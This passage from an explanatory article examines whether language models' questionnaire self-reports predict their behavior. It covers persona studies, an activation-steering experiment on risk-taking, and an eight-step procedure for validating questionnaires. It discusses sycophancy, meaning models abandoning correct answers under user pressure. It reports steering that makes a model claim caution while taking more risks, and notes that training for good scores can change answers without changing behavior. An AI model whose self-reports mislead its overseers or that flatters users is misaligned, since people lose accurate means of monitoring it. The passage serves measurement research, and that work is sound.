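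Kocielnik and colleagues instead used 30 varied personas and separate conversations. The personas generally made self-reports more repeatable but did not restore the link between self-reports and behavior. The correlation rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. A persona can therefore make a model's self-description distinct and steady without making its behavior equally distinct.

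### Changing self-reports and behavior from inside the model

Changing a model's prompt doesn't show whether its questionnaire answers and task behavior fail to match because questionnaires and tasks put it in different situations. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues addressed this by making the same change inside a model during both the questionnaires and the tasks. They used activation steering. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, and activation steering adds another list, called a direction, to these numbers to shift the model's output in a particular way.

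A common way to build a direction is to give the model two contrasting sets of texts, such as descriptions of bold and cautious people, and subtract the average internal numbers for one set from those for the other. The researchers built directions from four kinds of material and tested them on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behavior with the card and balloon tasks and collected self-reports with a Big Five test and a questionnaire about risky activities.

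Adding any direction may change the output somewhat, so the researchers also added random ones. The table shows the number of tests in which a direction had a clearly larger effect than the random ones.

| Material for the direction | Changed behavior | Changed self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers or Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in the task | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
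| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the task | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Making a model describe itself as a risk-taker did not make it take more risks. Only the directions from task instructions reliably changed both the model's self-description and its behavior, and much of their effect on behavior came from cues about quantity. In the card game, an instruction to take risks is also an instruction to choose a large number. After the researchers removed such cues, 32% of the effect on behavior remained.

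The directions derived from the model's own choices strongly changed its behavior in the task they came from, but kept only 7% of that effect in the other task. They may therefore represent a way of playing one game rather than a general appetite for risk. This fits the finding that people's behavior in one risk task correlates only weakly with their behavior in another.

The researchers could shift a model's behavior and self-reports together by combining a direction that changed behavior with one that changed self-reports. Reversing one of the two made the model report more caution while taking more risks, or less caution while taking fewer. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. So someone with access to a model's internal numbers could make its questionnaire answers misleading.

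These experiments show what can change a model's self-reports and behavior, but not what produces them in ordinary use, so the two could still match in an unaltered model. The models were also small, and every task involved a single decision. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a questionnaire measures the same internal setting that governs behavior, at least for risk-taking in these models.

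### Validating a questionnaire before relying on it

The studies suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to use a questionnaire in place of a behavioral test.

1. Decide what the questionnaire has to predict. Choosing between models requires a comparison of many models. Monitoring one model requires many settings of that model, including the system prompts it will have in use. Evidence for one purpose does not carry over to the other.

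2. Write questions about the specific behavior and situation, and balance them so that a habit of agreeing cannot produce a high score. "When a user disputes a correct answer, I keep it" is better than "I am independent." A high Cronbach's alpha is not enough, since the questionnaire by Contreras had one for every trait.

3. Check that the behavior repeats. Measure it twice, in separate conversations and with different examples, and calculate how well the two sets of scores correlate. Do the same for the questionnaire. The correlation between the two measures should not exceed the square root of the product of these reliabilities, apart from chance. If they are 0.50 for the behavior and 0.90 for the questionnaire, the limit is √(0.50 × 0.90) = 0.67. If the behavior does not repeat at all, no questionnaire can predict it.

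4. Keep the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. Adding a third condition, with both in one conversation, shows how much the questions change the behavior. If a model gives in to 30% of users normally but to 10% after answering questions about sycophancy, the questionnaire is acting as an instruction.

5. Score the behavior without relying only on model judges. Counts are best where they fit, such as the number of correct answers a model abandons. Otherwise, people should rate enough replies from every model to check that the judges put the models in the same order as people do.

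6. Set a minimum for success before looking at the results, and report the uncertainty. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.7 by the standard formula. With 50 models, it is about 0.14 to 0.61. The true uncertainty is larger if some of the models are related.

7. Compare the questionnaire with a small behavioral test of the same cost. Answering 44 items takes 44 short prompts, and the same number of prompts could present 44 users who dispute an answer. If that small sample predicts the full behavioral test better, the questionnaire has no advantage.

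8. Test the final version on models, tasks and wordings that played no part in its design. Repeat the check when the model or its system prompt changes, and whenever a developer starts training or selecting models for good scores, because that can change the answers without changing the behavior.
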